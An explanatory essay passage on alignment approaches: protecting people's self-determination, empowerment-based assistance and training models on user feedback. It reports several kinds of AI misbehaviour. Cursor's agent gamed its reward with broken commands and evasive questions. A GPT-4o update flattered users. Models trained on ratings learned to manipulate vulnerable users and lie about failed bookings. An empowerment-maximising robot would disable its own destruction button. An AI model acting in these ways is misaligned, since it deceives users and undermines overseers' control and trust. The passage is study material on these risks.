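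Boundaries can also conflict. A critic in the compilation post observed that killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated a boundary, yet most people would consider it right. The post's author wondered about a rule that minimises the total number of violations, but disliked how close it is to utilitarianism. Such a rule would turn the constraint back into a penalty, because the system could violate one person's boundary to protect two others.

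### Self-determination as the goal

Some forum writers would make self-determination part of an AI's objective. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that an AI serving a whole population must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences it adopts about *them*. Its main example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop, and nobody has any view about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave so that he no longer likes it, while an AI that gives him this influence will leave him alone. The post concludes that no AI can both do what a group wants and protect individuals in this way. The example is artificial, since real populations contain many people who care about autonomy, but it shows that following a majority protects Dave only as much as other people want.

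A critic replied that developers are much more likely to build AI that follows instructions than AI that serves humanity as a whole. The author answered that AI that follows instructions may come first, and AI that serves humanity later.

*On The Formal Definition of Alignment* addresses the persuasion problem by proposing that an AI supply accurate facts and the best plans for a person's current values, but never drive or predict changes in those values. When people and AIs discuss values, each side should be about equally likely to change its mind. A commenter thought this would amount to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The author disagreed because Yudkowsky's proposal lets the AI act on predicted values and override present ones. The commenter replied that the author had allowed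 manipulation of people with extremely dangerous values, so the AI would still have to look ahead and decide whose freedom to restrict.

The ban on driving change is also hard to follow. An assistant has to choose which of many true facts to mention, and a teacher who learns how former patients felt a year after the same operation may come to care less about a month in hospital. If the assistant is not allowed to predict this effect, it cannot avoid it.

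Under a third proposal, an AI would refuse to override people's choices or values, except to protect a few nearly universal values, such as not killing. The AI could state facts but could not set out to change anyone's beliefs. A critic asked what the AI should say if a religious couple's children ask whether God exists, assuming that the truthful answer is no. The author replied that the AI would answer truthfully even if the parents had told it not to, because the instruction would impose their will on the children. The critic expected the parents to ban the children from using the AI, and the author said that the AI must not stop the parents from doing so.

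## Increasing a person's ability to choose without inferring their goals

An AI that is forbidden to override someone still needs a way to decide how to help them. One proposal is that it should make more outcomes available and let the person choose. Unlocking a door, for example, helps someone who wants to go through it and does no harm to someone who doesn't, so the AI may not need to know what the person wants.

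### Counting options in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the maximum mutual information between a person's actions, A, and the later state of the world, S:

empowerment = max I(A ; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

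Suppose a person has to leave a hallway by one of four doors, each leading to a different room. If only one door opens, they end up in the same room whatever they try, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If all four open and the person uses each equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which room they will end up in, and knowing which door they took removes all of it. Their empowerment is therefore log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An AI that unlocks the other three doors adds 2 bits without knowing where the person wants to go.

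Empowerment measures only differences that the person controls. If two of the four doors led to the same room, the person's empowerment with all four open would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If every door led to one of four rooms picked at random, the person could still end up in any of them, but their empowerment would be 0.

### Estimating influence from a person's actions

The maximum is hard to compute in a large world. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace it with *effective empowerment*, which measures how much influence a person's actions have given how the person actually behaves:

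E = expected Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the situation they are in, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment. If the person takes the kitchen door half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time, four open doors give 1.8 bits. If they always take the kitchen door, unlocking the other three adds nothing.

The estimator works like this:

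1. Record situations, the actions that the person and the assistant took, and the states that followed.
2. Train a neural network to pick out, from a batch of later states, the one that really followed a given situation and pair of actions.
3. Train a second network to do the same without seeing the person's action.
4. Subtract the second network's score from the first. The difference estimates the logarithm of how much more likely the person's action made that later state.
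5. Use the difference as the assistant's reward, and train the assistant by trial and error.

If the person uses four open doors equally often, taking the kitchen door raises the chance of reaching the kitchen from 1/4 to 1. The ratio is 4, so the reward is 2 bits. With one open door, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link to what people want. If the person is noisily rational and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

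√E ≤ (β/e) J

where J is the person's average reward. More empowerment therefore puts a higher floor under the reward, and quadrupling E doubles the floor. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. J is an average over those reward functions, so the theorem promises nothing to a particular person, and real wants are surely not spread so evenly.

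The first experiments used a grid in which a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as AvE, an earlier empowerment method, but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second set of experiments used the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook that imitated human players.

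| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. But the method that inferred rewards barely beat the random assistant in one kitchen and did no better than it in the other two, so the comparison shows little about what good goal inference could achieve. In one episode, the empowerment assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead, as intended, but a cook in a hurry might have preferred help with the fuller pot.

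### Stopping where the person should decide

Programmers who use AI often get a suggestion that starts well and then does something they did not intend. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to stop before that point. The more predictable the next word of a program is, the less information it can carry about the finished program. Predictable text therefore gives its writer little influence over the program, so the assistant can write it and leave the rest to the person.

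To find where the predictable part ends, Ellis and colleagues cut a program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of each following token (a word or part of a word). They kept the longest stretch whose combined probability was above 2^−η, where η is a number the designer sets, and trained the assistant to produce that stretch. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 95, 90, 97 and 30 percent. The combined probability is 83 percent after three tokens and 25 percent after four. If η is 0.32, the threshold is 80 percent, so the stretch ends after the third token. If η is 4, the threshold is about 6 percent, so the stretch continues past the fourth.

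The training data consisted of 4,138 competition problems, each with one attempted solution, successful or not, by Google's model Gemma 3. The method needed no human ratings. In simulations, Gemma also acted as the programmer, and assistants trained this way raised Gemma's success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline trained on ordinary completions. Because Gemma had written the solutions in the training data, the assistants had in effect been trained on the same programmer they were tested with, but they also outperformed the baseline when a Llama model replaced Gemma.

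Eighteen people then tried two assistants, both using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing which was which. One had the new training, with η at 4, and the other was the original model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

| | Trained to empower | Original model, capped |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
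| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People clearly preferred the trained assistant, but this may be only because its suggestions were fewer and shorter. The study did not test an equally brief assistant trained another way.

A model's uncertainty is also an imperfect sign that a decision matters. It may be high because a function name is obscure, and a person may regret an action that was predictable. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could automatically take any action the person would predictably have taken. If a viewer has watched for an hour on 28 of the last 30 nights, the predictable action at the end of a clip is to watch another, so such an assistant would start the next clip, as autoplay does.

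### Options nobody values

Empowerment counts every outcome a person can bring about, including ones they don't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. One assistant makes all four goals reachable. Another blocks them all and provides seven switches that affect nothing else. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The first assistant allows only 13 histories (reaching any of four goals at any of three moves, or reaching none), or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore block the goals and provide the switches.

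Effective empowerment partly avoids this, because switches that nobody touches add nothing to it. For the same reason, a new option may not count until the person starts to use it. This is a problem for people who, as Gabriel noted, have learned to want less because they had few opportunities.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether people achieve what they intended. If someone swapped the signs on the four doors, people would walk into the wrong rooms, but their empowerment would still be 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result about how much information a person's path gives about their goal. In their example, scrambling an interface leaves this information at 0.9 bits but reduces the person's chance of success from 90 percent to 0.

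Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by goals instead. They start with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, they estimate C_g, the chance that the person would attain it if they tried:

power = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

An exponent ζ above 1 favours goals that the person can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham usually set it to 2. Four rooms that the person can certainly reach still give 2 bits. The useless switches add nothing because they are not on the list. Swapping the signs removes all of the person's power.

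An AI can use this measure to choose what to do even when a person's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want. The smoker from earlier might want to smoke or want to quit. Suppose the chances are as follows.

| What the assistant does | Chance she smokes if she wants to | Chance she quits if she wants to | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 20% | −0.1 |
| Hides her cigarettes | 30% | 80% | −0.5 |
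| Puts nicotine patches in the drawer | 95% | 60% | 0.3 |

The patches do best, and the assistant does not have to decide which reading of her behaviour is right.

### Too many choices and too much help

A longer menu always increases empowerment if each option leads somewhere different. But under Heitzig and Potham's measure, power peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2, because a noisily rational person is more likely to pick the wrong option from a longer menu.

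| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Power in bits | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |

The limit is useful, but a menu from which people choose wrongly almost half the time is not ideal. Raising ζ to 5 would shorten the menu to about five options, from which people would choose correctly 83 percent of the time. Neither version includes the time and effort of choosing.

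A robot that aims to increase a person's ability to choose also has a reason to check its instructions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) considers a person who gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time and loses little by waiting. The robot does best to ask for confirmation once. It eventually obeys, because commands would not help the person attain anything if the robot never carried them out.

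Some people just want a result and don't want to make choices about it. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to serve these people too, because its objective rewards it for committing to respond predictably to commands. If "make dinner" reliably produces dinner, the person can attain one more goal. Ellis and colleagues' assistant suits them less well, because it hands the work back wherever it is uncertain, even if the person doesn't care about the decision.

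People who want fewer options are harder to accommodate. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept limits on their own phone use, and an assistant that counted options would count each limit as a loss. It could also count the ability to set a limit as an option, but once the limit took effect, it would still have a reason to help the person get round it.

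Help can also leave people less able to manage alone. Suppose one of the four doors is open and the person cannot unlock the others. A robot that always unlocks doors on request gives the person 2 bits. A robot that teaches the person to pick locks also gives 2 bits, so the measure does not favour teaching. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might fail. With a 10 percent chance of failure, relying on the robot is worth 1.8 bits, and teaching becomes the better choice. They have not tested this, and Ellis and colleagues studied how people used suggestions but not what they could write unaided afterwards.

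### Power over time and across people

Heitzig and Potham's full objective covers many people and looks ahead. Let X_h be the sum Σ C_g^ζ for person h, roughly the number of goals that they can reliably attain. The robot maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ U(sₜ), where U = −(Σ X_h^−ξ)^η

The inner sum is over people, and a positive ξ gives most weight to those with the fewest options. Setting η above 1 discourages the robot from giving people a lot of power at one time and little at another.

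In a test of the 2025 version, a locked door in a small grid separated a person from their goal. The robot was not given the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

They say the formula protects a person's last choice between two options when ξ is 1. If two people have two options each, each contributes 1/2 to the inner sum, for a total of 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain to the other can bring the total back down to 1. But the protection fails with three people. If each has two options, the total is 1.5. If one drops to a single option while the other two rise to more than four each, the total falls below 1.5, which the robot counts as an improvement. A higher ξ protects one person's choice against gains to more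 people, but gains to a large enough group can always outweigh it. The formula therefore works like the penalties in the previous section, not like a constraint.

Looking ahead also brings back paternalism. The operation that the retired teacher refused would have given her ten more years of choices, so a robot that maximised her long-term power would have a reason to arrange it anyway. The robot also has a reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if someone pressed it. It would normally leave a pause button working, unless its help were valuable enough or it expected people to pause it too often.

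Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these effects and the possibility that the robot would mislead people about one another if false beliefs made their goals easier to attain. They also mention using the measure as a constraint on some other objective, for example by forbidding the robot to reduce long-term power. This would remove the incentive to force the operation on the teacher, but it might sometimes leave the robot with no permissible action.

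### Bystanders

An assistant that serves one person can reduce another's options as a side effect. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random five-by-five grids. They trained assistants either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to advance the user's inferred goal. They counted a bystander as disempowered if it had less effective empowerment than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

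| What the assistant can do | Bystanders disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystanders disempowered, inferred-goal objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The second case counts as disempowerment only in comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box.

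The results favour empowerment over goal inference when the assistant is powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze bystanders because their movements interfered with its plans, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumed bystanders would move at random. Even so, empowering the user disempowered the bystander in at least a quarter of layouts.

In another experiment, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But it significantly reduced the user's reward, and the assistant had to know what actions the bystander could take.

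Another problem is that some options give a person power over others. Under a simple count of options, a key to a neighbour's house is worth as much as a key to the person's own spare room, because both let them enter more rooms. Heitzig and Potham leave the question of how one person influences another's power to future work.

### Whether serving people's intentions depletes their agency

Empowerment is one way to protect people's ability to choose. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that such protection has to be a separate goal, because an AI that only does what people intend will gradually take that ability away. The argument runs roughly as follows:

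1. An intent-aligned system looks for actions that people will judge to fit their intentions.
2. Its actions also influence what people intend later.
3. Simple, predictable intentions are easier to satisfy than varied ones.
4. So a system that optimises for satisfied intentions will tend to simplify them, even if it is honest and does not seek power.
5. People may not notice, because they can feel in control of a choice without having much influence over it.

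A forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation of this process. A simulated person chooses repeatedly among four actions that give equal rewards on average. The value of each action drifts at random, and an AI raises the value of the action it recommends, with 1/200 of the force of the drift. By the end of 10,000 steps, the person chooses only one action. Nothing in the model restores variety, which makes this outcome much easier to reach. The person also collects far more reward than without the AI, so whether the AI has harmed them depends on how valuable the lost options were.

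Mitelut and colleagues would add a term to the AI's objective:

Σ uᵢ f(gᵢ)

Here f(gᵢ) is the value of goal i to the person's well-being after the AI's action, taking into account how attainable the goal is. The factor uᵢ is 1 if this value has not fallen, and otherwise a number chosen to penalise the loss. The penalty is meant to stop large gains in some goals from justifying the complete loss of others. But the formula as written doesn't do this, because a goal whose value falls to 0 contributes 0 whatever the penalty. If two goals are worth 5 each and an action raises one to 12 and destroys the other, the total still rises from 10 to 12. A penalty proportional to the fall would work better.

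One commenter on the summary replied that people typically value having several good options, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve those options. On this view, agency is a small part of the general problem and needs no separate solution. The post's author answered that agency needs priority, probably outside the usual optimisation, because other goals would otherwise erode it. The author added that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink.

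The commenter is right that a correct and stable model of people's values would include agency. But the argument is about systems that change the values they are learning, and such a system could accurately learn that someone no longer minds having few options. Still, the conclusion that agency loss is guaranteed is too strong. To cause that loss in this way, a system needs both the ability to influence people's wants and an objective that rewards it for doing so. A system that only carries out today's request may have no such incentive. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to increasingly judge what preserves human agency, which would take one more decision away from the people concerned.

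### What the method still has to know

None of these methods has to identify a person's actual goal, but each relies on some assumption about which outcomes matter.

| Measure | What counts as an option | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Any distinguishable later state | A description of the world that says which states differ |
| Effective empowerment | Later states that depend on what the person actually does | A record of the person's actions |
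| Ellis and colleagues' stopping rule | A point where the next token is hard to predict | Text by similar writers and a threshold |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | Attaining a goal on the list | A list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each |

Even the first measure is not neutral. If the description of a room includes the position of every speck of dust, an assistant can add many bits by letting the person rearrange the dust. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive their list of goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would require no data about any particular person. A goal missing from the list would not count, however much someone wanted it.

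The method still needs a model of how people pursue goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a planner. In the smoking example, the assistant did not have to know whether the woman wanted to quit, but it did need to know that she would succeed 20 percent of the time if she tried. Her behaviour alone does not reveal either fact, so the method avoids only one of the two unknowns in inferring what a person wants.

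Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle ground between their approach and assistance games. The robot weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updates the weights as it watches them. Suppose it can unlock either the kitchen door or the other three doors. If the weights are equal, it unlocks the three, but once it puts the probability that the person wants the kitchen above 50 percent, it unlocks only the kitchen door.

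## Training AI systems on what users do

Companies that run AI systems keep large records of how people use them, and some train new versions of their models on those records. The training objective rewards outputs that led to a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion or a return visit. The resulting model serves all users, including those whose behaviour was not recorded.

### What the logs contain

| Signal | What the company records | What else could explain it |
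|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A rating of one reply | The reply was flattering |
| Accepted suggestion | The person kept what the model offered | They accepted it without reading it |
| Lasting edit | The model's text or code is still there later | Nobody has found the mistake yet |
| Rephrased or repeated request | The person asks again, often with a correction | They changed their mind |
| Continued use | Another message, or a longer session | The model still hasn't answered the question |
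| Return visit | The person comes back the next day or week | Habit or loneliness |

Ratings and corrections are stated preferences that people express while using a product. The other signals are behaviour, so using them to infer what people want has the same difficulties as revealed preference.

Users rarely tell a chatbot that they are satisfied. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 1.25 percent of the messages expressed satisfaction, 26.5 percent tried the same request again with feedback or added detail, and 4.8 percent repeated it unchanged. After the fifth turn, 83 percent of users' messages were attempts to get a better answer by adding feedback. Chat logs therefore contain far more evidence of what displeased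 people than of what pleased them. Someone who leaves without comment may have been satisfied or may have given up.

### From a log to a new model

A company can turn these records into a training objective in six steps:

1. Log what the model did and how the user responded.
2. Label each response with a number. In the scheme that *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes, words like "incorrect" or "redo" in the next message contribute −1, and words like "thanks" contribute up to +1.
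3. Fit a reward model, which is a second model that predicts the label for replies nobody has rated. Alternatively, use the labels directly as weights on the recorded examples.
4. Update the main model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
5. Deploy the new model.
6. Log again.

Training on user behaviour requires fresh data after each update because the new model behaves differently, so records of the old one no longer describe it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Tab model on whether users accept its suggestions. The training calculation is valid only for suggestions from the model being trained, so the company has to deploy each new version to collect more data.

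A small calculation shows how strongly training can magnify a slight preference. Suppose a chatbot often hears about people's plans, and it praises the plan half the time and points out a flaw half the time. Users give a thumbs-up to 12 percent of the praise and 10 percent of the criticism. A common training rule maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old model. The best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

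old probability × exp(reward / τ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as noisy rationality, with users' approval in the place of value. If τ is 0.01, training multiplies the odds of praise by e², or about 7.4, so the chatbot now praises 88 percent of plans. If the approval rates stay the same and the company trains again from the new model, the figure rises to 98 percent. Users were almost indifferent between the two replies, but they now hardly ever hear about a flaw.

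### Reported gains

Training on user behaviour can make models more useful. When a WildChat user corrected an answer, Jin and colleagues had a model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite the answer using the correction. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, giving it a short profile of each user during training. OpenAI's model o3 compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers.

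| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| On rewrites made without seeing the user's correction | 46.3% |
| On rewrites that used the correction | 52.0% |

Most of the gain came from practice on realistic requests. The model improved by 14 points without access to anyone's corrections, and by another 6 with them. Ten human judges also preferred the fully trained model to the untrained one 73 percent of the time.

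Nearly all of this improvement disappeared when Jin and colleagues removed a filter that discards poor examples. The filter uses a separate reward model to reject any rewrite that scores below the original. The researchers use it to remove harmful or inconsistent feedback, but they also count signals that conflict with "common expectations" as noise. Someone with unusual wants might therefore have little effect on the model, even if they expressed those wants clearly.

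Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains its coding agent on billions of tokens of user interactions from the live product and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In tests on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training a shopping agent on shoppers' behaviour mainly improved its recommendations, while training it on corrections they made in conversation mainly improved how it dealt with their concerns.

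Cursor's agent also learned to game its reward. The company had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost nothing for code it did not write, and the rate of editing fell until the company changed the reward. In an assistance game, a question is a sign that the assistant is unsure what the person wants, but Cursor's agent asked partly to avoid a penalty.

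Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to keep cheating, because real users with work to do will notice. They also argue that a better score means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The argument is fairly convincing for code, since users can tell whether it works, but weaker for personal advice, since users may never find out what better advice would have done.

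### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with them whatever they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

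OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May, reporting that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

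The chatbot that judges plans shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.01 higher for criticism than for praise, while the reward from thumbs data is 0.02 higher for praise. If the thumbs data make up 20 percent of the total reward, criticism scores 0.004 higher overall. At 50 percent, praise scores 0.005 higher. Praise overtakes criticism once the thumbs data make up more than a third of the total, even if neither signal changes.

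The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, but none of the evaluations the company relied on to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users liked the new version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

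Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, return visits can reveal that a product is harmful, because people who expect to lose by using it stay away. In this test, both ratings and return visits were higher for the new version. A company may take that as confirmation, but flattery can raise both measures.

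Withdrawing the update did not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also came to regard as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The cases do not establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused, but they show that some users were in no state to judge whether its approval was good for them.

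### Whether people prefer flattery

Several experiments have tested whether people choose flattering models that serve them worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, but its answers left them less willing to repair a quarrel with someone else.

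In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. About 55 percent chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic model found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

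That difference is small, and the group that talked to the sycophantic AI spent no less time with other people. Still, a developer who looked only at ratings of the conversations would have seen only advantages. Kirk and colleagues' trial of friendly chatbots found a similar gap between how much people enjoyed the chatbots and how much they benefited from them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that discussing a decision with a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which made 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. The two sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations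 closer together with a chat than without one. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent had expected the two sides to move apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from the chatbot's facts and arguments and allow for its bias. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, this effect shrank. People also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, so training on their approval would not have favoured it.

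These findings are compatible if people like flattery only up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering model with a neutral one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering model with an even more flattering one. The topics also differed. An investment problem has facts that can change someone's mind, while a model's only information about a quarrel usually comes from the person describing it. Both studies report averages, however, and a model that adapts to each user can treat a small group very differently from everyone else.

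### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user. The conversations covered four situations, and in each, some harmful behaviour earned better ratings.

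| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | To claim that it succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | To agree, however extreme the view |

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. In a further experiment on the therapy-style chats, only 2 percent did, and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to use what it knew about each user to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harm in the small group while advising the others properly. This strategy earned the highest score under the training objective because it gave each group what it rewarded. Williams and colleagues point out that personalisation and a hidden fault that appears only with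 certain users can be the same thing.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style chats, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. But in the booking task, it taught the model to stop lying to users and instead talk them out of booking, which is harder to notice. Tests for sycophancy and toxic language often found nothing unusual, and when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched the original model's.

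The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning, which nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user. If a designer had asked such a system whether it was serving people's interests, it would therefore have answered yes and sounded sincere.

The simulation could not show how many real users behave like the vulnerable 2 percent, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They repeated the result with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Later events support part of the finding. Cursor's agent learned to exploit gaps in a live reward, and the GPT-4o update showed that real users' ratings can make a model more flattering. But GPT-4o's flattery was obvious and reached everyone, so complaints arrived almost at once, and a model that flattered only 2 percent of users would probably have stayed in use longer.

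### When the reward function can change

So far, the model has exploited wants that people already had. Training on behaviour can also reward a system for changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of situations, s
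- a set of possible states of the person, θ, each covering whatever affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set of actions for the AI, a
- a rule that gives the probability of the next s and the next θ, given the current s, θ and a
- a reward function R_θ for each θ

In a DR-MDP, the robot's actions can change θ, whereas in an ordinary assistance game θ stays fixed and the robot only has to learn it.

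Suppose a viewer opens a video app on ten evenings, and each time the AI can show either channels they follow or clips that make them angry. At first, the viewer wants to unwind. An evening of the clips makes them want to feel angry the next evening, while an evening of their own channels makes them want to unwind again. Each evening's reward depends on what the viewer wants that evening.

| | Viewer wants to unwind | Viewer wants anger |
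|---|---|---|
| AI shows followed channels | 2 | 0 |
| AI shows angry clips | −3 | 5 |

If the AI always shows the followed channels, it scores 2 on each of the ten evenings, for a total of 20. If it always shows angry clips, it loses 3 on the first evening but changes what the viewer wants, so it gains 5 on each of the other nine and scores higher overall, with a total of 42.

That total measures each evening against what the viewer wanted at the time. An AI could also measure all ten evenings against what the viewer wanted at the start or at the end.

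| Wants used to judge | Followed channels | Angry clips | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −30 | Shows the followed channels |
| Current | 20 | 42 | Makes the viewer want anger |
| Final | 20 | 50 | Makes the viewer want anger |

Scoring outcomes by a person's final wants gives the AI the most freedom to influence people, because only the wants they have after its influence count. Angry clips then score higher even if there is only one evening, by 5 to 2. When current wants are used instead, angry clips score higher only from the third evening on.

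Serving a person's initial wants protects this viewer, but it can also trap people in the wants they started with. If the viewer had wanted angry clips at the start, the AI would have kept showing them and tried to reverse any change in the viewer's taste. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. An AI that serves initial wants can even change a person in ways that go against the spirit of those wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

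Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommenders on engagement over time comes closest to using people's current wants, since every click reflects the person's state at that moment. Training on ratings of finished answers comes closer to using their final wants, because people rate an answer after it has already affected them.

An AI that looks only a short way ahead has fewer reasons to influence people. The angry clips, for example, take three evenings to produce a net gain, judged by the person's current wants. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for changes that cannot be undone. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that maximises current wants will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. But a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which raises tonight's clicks but lowers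 the person's trust later.

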